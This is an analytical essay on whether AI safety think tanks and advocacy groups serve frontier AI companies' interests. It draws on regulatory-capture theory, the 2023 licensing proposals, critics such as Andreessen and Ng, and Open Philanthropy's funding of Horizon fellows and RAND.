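# Do AI safety think tanks serve the interests of frontier AI companies? The accusation and the evidence

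## What the accusation claims and how it can be tested

A network of think tanks, advocacy organisations and research groups works mainly on the risk that advanced artificial intelligence will cause severe or catastrophic harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping human control. Since 2023 these safety groups have helped shape AI policy in the United States, Britain and the European Union. Critics accuse them of serving the interests of the largest AI companies, knowingly or not, by promoting rules that keep smaller competitors out or that draw governments away from stricter rules.

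Frontier AI companies, or frontier labs, train the most capable general-purpose models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The safety groups do different kinds of work. The Center for AI Safety does research and lobbies through a sister organisation. The Future of Life Institute campaigns and gives grants, and METR tests the labs' models for dangerous abilities. Much of the field's money comes from Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who invested early in Anthropic.

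The critics come from three camps that otherwise agree on little. Accelerationists, mostly investors, founders and officials, want fast AI development with as few AI-specific rules as possible. In October 2025 one of them, the White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic itself of seeking regulatory capture. Open-source advocates want everyone to stay free to publish and use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. AI-ethics critics want governments to deal first with harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and bad working conditions, and with the power of the companies behind it. So critics accuse the same think tanks of wanting too much regulation and of wanting the wrong, industry-friendly kind.

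### Regulatory capture, with and without bad faith

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public. The idea owes most to George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the phrase does not appear in Stigler's paper.

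Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, treated regulation as something that industries demand and politicians supply. He held that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products (butter producers would like margarine suppressed) and help with fixing prices. An industry usually prefers control of entry to cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. As an example of such control, he cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American airlines and had not allowed a new trunk line to start since its creation in 1938.

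Another example is more useful for reading AI bills, because it shows that where a rule sets its threshold can be better evidence of whom it helps than anything its sponsors say. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a payload of 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways. Trucks that served only one station could carry 14,000 pounds. It is hard to think of a road-safety reason for halving the limit when a truck serves a second station.

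Stigler's general rule is too strong, and an anniversary essay in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among his article's weaknesses. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) sets out the milder view of Sam Peltzman, an economist in the same tradition, that even a rule that does good on balance can weaken competition. The US requires companies to prove new drugs safe and effective, which is expensive, and large established firms bear that cost far more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, and many small banks left the business. Neither example depends on corruption, and the rules may still be worth having.

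Bruce Yandle added sincere campaigners to the theory in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), written when he was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. Some American states and towns used to shut bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the laws too, because their legal competitors had to close for the day. Yandle thought this kind of politics succeeds best when the "solution" to a real public concern also moves money to an organised group.

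The mechanism can work even if the Baptists never take the bootleggers' money, meet them, or know that they exist. The Baptists are useful because they are sincere, so showing that safety researchers believe what they say does not answer the charge. Nor does a lab's profit from a rule mean that the rule's supporters are dishonest. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, explicitly casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists.

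The analogy is imperfect because a bootlegger already sold outside the law, so a closing law put no burden on him, while a frontier lab would have to obey the AI law it supposedly wants. The lab gains only if the law burdens its rivals more than it burdens the lab, and that depends on the details of the statute.

### Four claims inside one accusation

People who make the accusation often run together four claims, and evidence for one of them may be worthless for another.

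The agency claim is that safety groups act for the labs, either by taking direction from them or by limiting their demands to what the labs will accept. Evidence that lab staff privately decide a group's positions would support the claim, as would evidence that a group consistently goes quiet when a lab objects. A group that campaigns for a bill the labs are lobbying to defeat, or that sues a lab, is evidence against it. This is the easiest of the four claims to refute because it makes a definite prediction about how groups behave.

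The effect claim is that the rules safety groups want favour incumbents, whatever anyone intended. Evidence for it would include compliance costs that small developers cannot afford, duties that only a company with a closed model can perform, or a shift of market share towards the large labs after a law takes effect. Exemptions for small firms and a steady arrival of new competitors would count against it. Most AI laws are too new to have produced market evidence, so for now people argue mostly from the text of the bills. Even a proven effect might not be capture in the academic sense. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as an outcome against the public interest that industry influence brought about. A rule that a safety group won entirely on its own would not meet that definition, even if it enriched the labs.

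Another version of the accusation is that money, jobs or access shape what the groups do. A group may depend on one funder, its staff may hope to work at a lab, and it may need a lab's permission to test a model. Any of these could soften its work without anyone asking for that. But a list of grants proves little, because funders look for people who already agree with them. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that companies can support "people who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs". It would be better evidence if funded groups were less critical of a lab than unfunded groups with similar views, or if groups changed their positions after receiving money. It would count against the claim if grantees attacked a company in which their funder holds shares, or if groups with no such ties reached the same proposals.

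The framing claim comes mainly from the AI-ethics camp. It holds that talk of catastrophe takes attention, money and legislative time that would otherwise go to present harms, and makes the labs look like experts no government can do without. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* contends that official and philanthropic interest in existential risk strengthened governments' ties with the industry, since most of the resulting efforts were voluntary and led by industry. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that the evaluation frameworks and alignment methods companies present as answers to safety concerns also serve as tools for influencing the law.

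Records of hearings, budgets and bills would support the framing claim if they showed present harms disappearing from the agenda as catastrophic risk was added. Laws on discrimination or surveillance passed in the same sessions would count against it, especially if safety groups backed them. This claim is the hardest of the four to settle either way because nobody can observe what a legislature would have done with the time it spent on catastrophic risk.

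Safety groups often defend themselves by pointing out that labs fought their bills. This is a good defence against the agency claim, because a good agent would not keep costing its employer money. But it does not disprove the claim, because labs compete with one another and a group could in principle serve one lab against the rest. Companies' public statements are also an imperfect guide to what they want. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support AI regulation in public support it much less in private.

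The same defence is almost no answer to the framing claim. Suppose that a lab would most like to have no law, would accept a narrow law on catastrophic risk as second best, and would least like a broad law covering discrimination, copyright and working conditions. If the legislature takes up the narrow law, the lab will sincerely lobby against it, even though it is better off than if the same committee had spent the year on the broad law. Its opposition shows that it prefers no law to the narrow one, but not how it would compare the narrow law with a broad one that nobody wrote.

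A lab's opposition to a policy is only weak evidence against the effect claim. The lab presumably knows its own costs, but a large firm can sincerely object to a policy that costs it a little and hurts its competitors far more.

### When a compliance cost becomes a moat

Critics use the word "moat" for a lasting barrier to competitors created by rules. Suppose a law required every AI developer to write a safety plan, test its models and pay an outside auditor, at a fixed cost of $2 million a year. That would be 20% of revenue for a developer that earns $10 million a year, but 0.02% for one that earns $10 billion. Legislators may also include a threshold of revenue, training cost or computing power below which the law does not apply.

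| Version of the law | Firm with $10 million in revenue | Firm with $10 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| No threshold | pays $2 million, 20% of revenue | pays $2 million, 0.02% of revenue |
| Exempts firms below $500 million | pays nothing | pays $2 million, 0.02% of revenue |
| Legislators later lower the line to $5 million | pays $2 million, 20% of revenue | pays $2 million, 0.02% of revenue |

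Without a threshold, both firms pay $2 million, which is a thousand times larger as a share of the small firm's revenue. If each firm normally keeps a tenth of its revenue as profit, the small firm goes from earning $1 million to losing $1 million, while the large firm's profit falls from $1 billion to $998 million. The cost is a moat for the large firm if the small firm competes with it or might have done so, and the large firm could reasonably consider the $2 million well spent.

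With the exemption, the law no longer shields large firms from smaller competitors and slightly favours the small firm. The heaviest burden now falls on a developer just above the exemption threshold, which pays 0.4% of its revenue.

The critics reply that thresholds can be lowered later. Once the auditors, forms and enforcing agency exist, a legislature can put the small firm back at 20% by changing one number. Dean Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a fixed technical threshold will cover more models even if nobody changes it. Because the frontier moves quickly, a threshold that catches only the most advanced models today will soon catch a far broader range, including models from smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Ball would rather regulate companies than models. A proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025)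 would likewise apply frontier rules to large developers, identified by the whole firm's spending.

Stigler's article gives some reason to doubt that legislators will lower a threshold. He observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. When the US government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest got only 3.8%. According to people Wei and colleagues interviewed, companies tried to raise the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced. Both cases are weak evidence, since one is about oil and the other is a single episode of lobbying. The critics' reply is a forecast about what legislators will do, so it can be tested by tracking amendments to the thresholds.

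The dollar figures omit one reason to think regulation would keep competitors out and one reason to doubt it. Ball notes that developers of open-weight models often cannot monitor how people use their models, and cannot guarantee that safeguards survive once anyone can alter the parameters. A legal duty to do either would shut out developers who cannot comply, whatever their revenue above the threshold and whatever the paperwork costs. However, an economist interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that the idea of regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". A $2 million compliance bill adds 0.2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run. This argument is convincing for firms trying to reach the frontier, but weak for the much larger number that build smaller models or adapt existing ones.

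### What researchers have found about influence on AI policy

Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, by which Metcalf means that powerful organisations use regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, summarises Metcalf's case as resting on three features that make the field vulnerable: the technology changes fast, the companies know much more about it than any regulator does, and a few firms hold most of the resources. A regulator in that position has to rely on the firms for information, which the largest firms can best afford to supply.

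Metcalf then considers ways to reduce the risk. Dickinson, a law professor, goes further and concludes that legislators should mostly leave AI to existing tort, contract and fraud law, because new technology laws tend to entrench incumbents. Both are arguing about what is likely. The three features would threaten any demanding AI law, including one written by AI-ethics critics. They could as easily produce rules that are too weak as rules that shut competitors out.

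The technology industry's record makes it somewhat less likely that a lab supports regulation to keep out competitors, though it doesn't rule this out in any particular case. Ball writes that technology firms have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats against competition in recent decades". This concession weakens his own argument, because he is using public choice economics, Stigler's tradition, to argue against a central AI regulator. He adds in a note that large technology firms have often turned existing rules to their advantage instead of seeking new ones, and gives the example of Amazon's careful path around antitrust law. He gives no count of lobbying campaigns, and his observation is about the technology industry in general, most of which never faced anything like an AI safety law. Ball worries more that other lobbies, such as lawyers, doctors and teachers, might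 use a central regulator to hold back AI that threatens their work.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a study Wei and colleagues did at the research organisation RAND, provides the most detailed evidence on how companies influence AI policy. They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, six with American advocacy groups, think tanks and a foundation, and four with European and British think tanks. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Two of the researchers then coded the transcripts. The abstract of the published version lists the six channels that came up most often.

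| Channel of influence | What it means | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | lobbying, private meetings, events | 13 |
| Academic capture | shaping research through funding, jobs or computing power | 10 |
| Information management | withholding or selecting what officials learn | 9 |
| Status | officials deferring to prestigious executives and engineers | 7 |
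| Media capture | influence through journalists and sponsored content | 7 |

Four experts named donations and gifts, and only one each named procedural obstruction and flooding officials with information.

The experts' remarks on agenda-setting are the study's most relevant evidence for the framing claim. Fifteen of the 17 experts raised the subject, but much of what they described was companies arguing against regulation altogether, saying that America must beat China, that safety rules hurt innovation, or that open-source software drives growth. Several experts did worry that voluntary commitments and documents such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published plan for handling severe risks, set the agenda for later laws. An AI-ethics researcher complained that the focus on generated text and images lets military, police and surveillance uses go ignored. These remarks are about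 companies, and the study did not ask whether safety groups help companies set the agenda. It does, however, count a company's donation to a think tank as a form of academic capture, and some experts thought that think tanks were open to the same pressures as universities.

The interviews offer little support for the claim that AI companies use policy to build moats. Most of the experts did not believe that industry had captured American AI policy, and most feared that capture would bring weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using AI policy against competitors. One of the three said that developers were not yet seeking moats because they had not yet commercialised their products successfully, which is a weaker reason now. A former congressional staffer came closer to the critics' view, and said that a large company may want the law to require what it already does so that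 its competitors have to match it. Seventeen interviews with a hand-picked sample, held when no general-purpose AI law was in force in the United States or Europe, cannot settle the matter. They do show that in early 2024 specialists from outside the industry mostly feared a different kind of capture from the one the accelerationists describe.

Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of some accusers, since companies that allege regulatory capture may have their own reasons to avoid regulation. They cite the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Meta's then chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, and Clément Delangue, who runs the open-source platform Hugging Face. This is a fair concern, but an accuser with a stake in the outcome can still be right. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, written during the British government's AI summit in November 2023, gave the open-source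 camp a better answer. It argued that not every safety rule amounts to capture and that some of the challengers to the biggest firms were also asking for government intervention.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) directly measured one channel of influence, the written comments that US federal agencies invite from the public when they plan a rule or want information. A company might use its comments to bury officials in technical material that only it can produce, which scholars call information capture. The study collected 13,698 comments from 40 proceedings on AI at ten agencies. It removed short comments, duplicates and attachments, which left 2,664, and used language models to extract every source they cited.

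Businesses cited less than every other group except private individuals. For comments of equal length, universities supplied 2.40 times as many citations as businesses, civil society organisations 2.32 times, government bodies 2.15 times, trade associations 1.67 times and private individuals 0.62 times. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little sign of information capture. They add that companies have much stronger channels in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony, and that they could not measure what effect any citation had on a regulator.

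The study's title uses the term "honest broker" for an expert who widens a policymaker's choices, and the study applies it to civil society organisations because they draw on every type of source. This reading is generous, because the data do not record which policy a comment supports, and a heavily footnoted comment may still push for one outcome. In addition, 38 commenters, 5% of the total, made over half of all the self-citations. Of those 38, 13 were civil society organisations and 10 were businesses. The study does not separate safety groups from other non-profits, so it does not show whether any of the 13 are safety groups.

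## The 2023 proposals to license advanced AI

In May 2023 the head of OpenAI asked the US Senate to require licences for the most powerful AI models. Two months later, researchers from safety groups and employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a detailed plan for regulating the same kind of models, with licensing as one option. At first sight, this case fits the accusation better than any other, because safety researchers worked with lab employees on rules similar to those a lab was seeking at the time.

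### What Altman asked for

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, six months after his company released ChatGPT. In his written evidence, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a certain level of capability. Registration only requires a developer to tell the government what it is doing, while licensing lets the government refuse permission.

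In the hearing itself, Altman spoke mostly of licences. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Altman wanted a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also wanted audits by independent experts and safety tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself out of its developer's control.

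Several of Altman's statements count against the idea that he wanted licensing to protect OpenAI from competitors. He told the senators that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and he warned against a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". He wanted lighter rules for start-ups, researchers and open-source developers, and said that the models then available did not need licences. But when Senator Cory Booker asked whether it was dangerous for so few companies to be able to build the most advanced models, Altman saw benefits as well as dangers, and one benefit was that there would be fewer companies to watch. Having fewer companies does make any inspection regime easier to run, though an incumbent would also be glad for a regulator to believe this.

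The other two witnesses disagreed with Altman. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI methods, wanted a stricter rule. He proposed a safety review, like those for new drugs, before anyone offers an AI product to a hundred million people, which would have covered ChatGPT. Marcus was also the witness who brought up regulatory capture, warning of rules that achieve nothing except to "keep out the little players". Christina Montgomery of IBM, a much older incumbent than OpenAI, opposed a new agency and asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology. The law firm Pillsbury listed Senators Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Booker among the supporters of a federal AI agency.

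### A plan by safety researchers and lab staff

The paper came out in July. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, started from three difficulties with the most capable models: dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in use, and the abilities spread quickly through open release, imitation or theft. They proposed three "building blocks" for regulation:

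- processes for setting safety standards, with AI developers, academics, ethicists and consumer representatives taking part
- registration and reporting requirements, so that regulators can see what developers are building
- mechanisms to make developers comply with the standards

Licensing is the most demanding of several options in the last of these. Governments could start with voluntary certification, or give an authority the power to investigate and fine. The paper calls licensing justified only for the highest-risk activities, when other approaches look inadequate, and says that applying it to the models of 2023 could be excessive. A government that adopted licensing could require a license to release a model, as it does with medicines. It could also require one to develop a model, since the model might be stolen before release. The paper notes that American law already requires special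 certification to test experimental aircraft and registration to possess certain dangerous pathogens.

The paper was more cautious about licences than Altman, who had put a licensing agency first on his list of reforms. It was also more specific about what developers would have to do. They would have to assess each model for dangerous capabilities, let outside experts examine it, base the release decision on the assessed risk, and keep checking the model after release. If they could not make a model safe enough, they would have to keep it off the market and consider deleting it.

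Eight of the 24 authors listed an AI company as an affiliation: four OpenAI, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere For AI, the research arm of a smaller developer. A ninth did the work as a contractor for OpenAI. Three of the six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The other three came from the Brookings Institution, the Centre for the Governance of AI (a research group in Oxford) and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (a British think tank). None of the authors worked for Meta, the large American company most committed to releasing its models' weights. A note on the first page says that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim, or endorsement by an author's employer.

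Co-authorship is stronger evidence of lab influence than a donation would be, because the companies' employees did part of the writing, while a donor can only hope to affect what a think tank writes. But it doesn't establish that the think tanks were acting for the companies. The author list doesn't show who persuaded whom, and the people most likely to take a governance job at OpenAI were those who had already worried about AI risk for years.

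Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that regulation "can increase the power of incumbents" and write that its designers should actively combat this. They say licensing could concentrate power in the companies that hold licences, so the government would also need the means to stop abuses of market dominance. They suggest subsidies to help smaller organisations comply. They also expect a continuing risk that rules will favour industry, because private companies hold much of the expertise. To counter this, they recommend independent advice, the involvement of a wide range of interest groups, and "cooling-off" periods before officials can take jobs with the firms they regulated.

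The paper openly acknowledges the problem, but it gives each of these remedies only a sentence or two, and a legislature in a hurry could easily adopt licensing without them.

### Cartels, extinction and open source

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI start-ups, had already made the best-known version of the accusation in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), an essay published three weeks after the hearing. He applied Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers to AI. In his version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI may destroy humanity, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from competition by start-ups and open source. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, because they are cynical operators and the Baptists are naive. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act,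 which he says left the banks that were "too big to fail" much larger.

In a podcast the next month, he said that with this barrier in place, a company would need "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people" to be in the AI business at all (Fortune, 2023). He also did not want the state to hold back the large labs. The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* summarised his programme as letting both big companies and start-ups build as fast as they can, with no protected position for anyone.

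In his essay, Andreessen goes beyond Yandle by calling some apparent Baptists bootleggers, namely anyone paid by a university, think tank, activist group or media outlet to "attack AI". This stretches the term too far, because a salaried researcher may gain from public alarm but, unlike a bootlegger, gets nothing from a cartel of AI vendors. Andreessen has a reasonable point about incentives, since an institute that exists to study a danger is unlikely to announce that the danger has passed. But the institute would have the same incentive even if its recommendations ruined OpenAI. He also includes "AI ethicists" among the people paid to be alarmed, so his charge covers many of the researchers who accuse the safety groups of helping the industry.

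He adds that the arguments need an answer on their merits, whatever the motives of the people making them. He answers that AI is mathematics and code, with no goals and no wish to kill anyone, and that those who fear it offer no testable hypothesis.

In October 2023 Andrew Ng made a narrower argument that relied less on hostility to regulation in general. Ng co-founded Google Brain and, as Business Insider noted, once taught Altman at Stanford. He told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies would "rather not have to try to compete with open source" and were therefore "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Business Insider quoted him calling this fear a weapon for lobbyists who wanted laws that would badly damage the open-source community. Within days, Yann LeCun of Meta made a similar charge on social media. He named Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google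 DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as the lobbyists, and predicted that if they succeeded, a handful of companies would control AI.

LeCun was hardly neutral, since he worked for the open-source competitor in question, or the largest one. Still, his and Ng's version is better than Andreessen's because they identify which competitors the labs had reason to fear. A company that sells access to a closed model loses customers when a competitor gives away one that is nearly as good, regardless of the size of that competitor's legal staff.

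Critics, some of them new, were still making this argument in the autumn of 2026. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, observed that the big American labs were warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models cut into their business. The timing is suggestive, but AI was also becoming more capable, so sincere warnings would have grown louder too. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) reported a similar complaint from Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, who said that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI favour could produce an oligopoly. Lonsdale is an investor in Anthropic, so he would presumably profit from one. Concern also came from a supporter of regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wanted the government to regulate AI but not to leave the solution to those two companies.

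### Whether the fear was the companies' invention

Ng's main evidence was a statement that the Center for AI Safety published on 30 May 2023, two weeks after the Senate hearing. The one-sentence statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) contrasted Altman's signature with the views of Ng, his former teacher.

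The statement did not mention licences, open source or any other policy, and many of its signatories were academics with no stake in a lab. Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who answered Ng by pointing out that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger. The technology industry as a whole did not take up the theme either, and the "large tech companies" Ng referred to were in practice three labs, one of them part of Google. Microsoft's chief technology officer signed, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the next month that he was not at all worried about the arrival of human-level AI, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had dismissed such fears for years.

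*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander 2026) gives two further reasons to think the fear is sincere. The first is a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at major AI conferences. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. The second is that the leaders of the AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies to protect. In early 2015, for example, months before OpenAI was founded, Altman wrote a blog post calling on governments to regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence.

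Both points are convincing against the claim that the labs invented the risk to sell or protect their products. They are much weaker against Andreessen's argument, because he accepts that the Baptists are sincere. Altman held his views before he had a commercial reason to, but that doesn't help him either, since a sincere belief can become profitable later.

Supporters of licensing could also say that it would bind the firms that asked for it. Graham asked Altman whether the agency should be able to put a company out of business by withdrawing its licence, and Altman agreed. But a firm seeking a monopoly could still want such a rule. The airlines in Stigler's example also needed permission to operate, and that requirement kept new rivals out. Licensing is most useful to firms that expect to get a licence, and OpenAI could reasonably expect one because it had a large safety staff and good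 contacts in Washington.

### Who would have needed a licence

The claim that licensing would have benefited frontier companies depends on where the threshold was set. Anderljung and colleagues suggested exempting, at least at first, any model that took less than about 10²⁶ floating-point operations to train. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic calculation, and the total number is a common measure of the computing used to train a model. At 2023 prices, 10²⁶ operations cost roughly $100 million. The paper put the cost of the most advanced existing models in the tens of millions, so probably nobody, including OpenAI, would have needed a licence on the day the law took effect.

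The first developers to need a license would have been those preparing to spend $100 million or more on computing for a single model, and they could afford the lawyers. Andreessen's claim that compliance costs would sink start-ups is wrong at this threshold. According to the paper, one advantage of measuring computing power is that it tracks a developer's ability to pay.

Altman told the Senate that a threshold of computing power would be the easiest to apply, but that he would rather define the threshold by what a model can do, such as helping to create new biological agents. That would have treated small firms worse, because capabilities quickly become cheaper. Ball estimates that the cost of any given capability falls about tenfold in a year. At that rate, if a model dangerous enough to need a licence cost $100 million to train in the first year, an equally dangerous one would cost $10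 million in the second and $1 million in the third. By then, the applicants for licences would include start-ups and university laboratories. There may be good reason to license them, since a model that helps people make a pathogen is dangerous however little it cost to train, but doing so would break Altman's promise to spare small developers.

The paper's appendix considers designs with opposite effects on smaller developers. One would lower the computing threshold over time as training methods improve, which would subject smaller developers to regulation. Another would regulate only models more capable than those already shown to be safe, which would exempt smaller developers as the frontier advanced. The paper makes no definite recommendation, so the proposal's long-run effect on competition depends on which design is adopted.

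Open-weight developers had more to fear, whatever their size. The paper calls open release a public good in general, but says developers should be able to withdraw a risky model at short notice, which nobody can do once the weights are public. It also mentions possible minimal requirements on the open release of models trained with ten or a hundred times less computing power than the threshold. By the paper's cost estimates, that would include models costing about $1 million. Such rules might be justified on safety grounds, but they would also have weakened the free substitutes for what OpenAI sold. The text therefore supports Ng's objection better than the others. The likely losers were Meta and the many small companies that build on downloadable models.

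### How the proposal ended

Congress never passed a licensing law, though Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who had led the May hearing, proposed licences from an independent oversight body as part of a framework they published in September 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI the following month came closer to the paper's second building block. It required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in the paper's appendix, but did not require them to ask permission. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

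By then OpenAI was instead asking for a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government, with relief from state AI laws for companies that took part. It proposed this in its March 2025 submission to the White House on the new administration's AI Action Plan. In May Altman returned to the Senate. Fortune (2025) contrasted his testimony with that of 2023, reporting that he now wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" and made winning the race for AI his main theme. OpenAI's position changed at some point in the 22 months between his first testimony and the March submission.

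It is hard to tell from this what OpenAI wanted in 2023. If it wanted licences mainly to keep out competitors, it gave up on them just as low-cost competitors were multiplying and that protection would have been worth more. But a licensing agency had no chance under an administration hostile to AI regulation, so even a company that wanted protection would have stopped asking for one. A company that sincerely wanted oversight might also have changed its request, but it is harder to explain why such a company would ask for relief from the only AI laws that American legislatures were passing.

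## Funded fellows in Washington and the AI-ethics critique

When Senator Blumenthal proposed licences for advanced AI in September 2023, one of the fellows in his office had come to Congress directly from OpenAI. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, not the Senate or OpenAI, paid the fellow's salary. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had in effect created Horizon, a nonprofit, the year before. Politico described the arrangement that October in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. In December it reported that the RAND Corporation, a think tank that Open Philanthropy also funded, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI.

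Critics have cited the two stories ever since as evidence that safety money shapes policy. The first also prominently featured a different complaint from AI-ethics researchers, that Congress was neglecting some harms.

### Who paid the fellows

Horizon gives people with technical backgrounds about ten weeks of part-time training. Fellows and potential host offices then choose each other, and Horizon funds a year or two of full-time work in the host office. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said in an interview for The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that most fellows had a base salary of $105,000 and recent graduates $70,000. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay people who work in Congress or federal agencies.

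Politico counted more than a dozen AI fellows. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the majority leader's three main lieutenants on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Other current and former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, on two congressional committees, and at think tanks such as RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

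The fellows' work there is less clear. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and an aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises chip-making. But Open Philanthropy had promised on a web page that fellows would take part in "drafting legislation", and photographs showed two of them at a closed Senate meeting on AI.

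Zwetsloot told Politico that the programme does not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk or direct anyone to a particular office. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said the funder had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. But an August 2022 recruitment document from Open Philanthropy listed people who shared the funder's concern with catastrophic risks among those the programme would consider, though it also said candidates did not need any particular worldview.

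Horizon was less financially independent than its director suggested. He described Open Philanthropy as one of several funders, and did not answer when Politico asked what share of the budget it provided. Tax filings collected by Granted AI, a grants database, list $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The three other foundations listed gave $210,000 between them. Such filings leave out individual donors, but Moskovitz and Tuna evidently provided most of the money.

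Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests. That is a sensible rule, and it would apply to any foundation. He also described Horizon as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress", which is inaccurate because Open Philanthropy is a philanthropic funder, although its main donor held shares in Anthropic. Zwetsloot answered that Congress needs its own technical staff so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower it, and that fellowships fill the gap until it hires them.

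### RAND and the executive order

RAND is far older and larger than the safety groups, and works mainly for the US government. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had been the founding director of CSET and then a technology adviser in the Biden White House. In September 2023 he joined the five-member Long-Term Benefit Trust that helps oversee Anthropic. Open Philanthropy gave RAND money to spend at Matheny's discretion. It recorded the first gift in April 2023, and its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another in October, the month Biden signed the order. The table combines these records with Politico's figures and the tax filings.

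| Recipient | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | $97 million in two grants | 2019 and 2021 |
| Horizon's first group of fellows | almost $3 million | 2022 |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | late 2022 |
| RAND, emerging technology | $5.5 million | April 2023 |
| RAND, biosecurity | $10 million | May 2023 |
| RAND, emerging technology | $10.5 million | October 2023 |
| Horizon, general support | $11.8 million | 2023 |

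Open Philanthropy later gave $6 million to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists a further $2.5 million in May 2025. Wei and colleagues also did their interview study at RAND.

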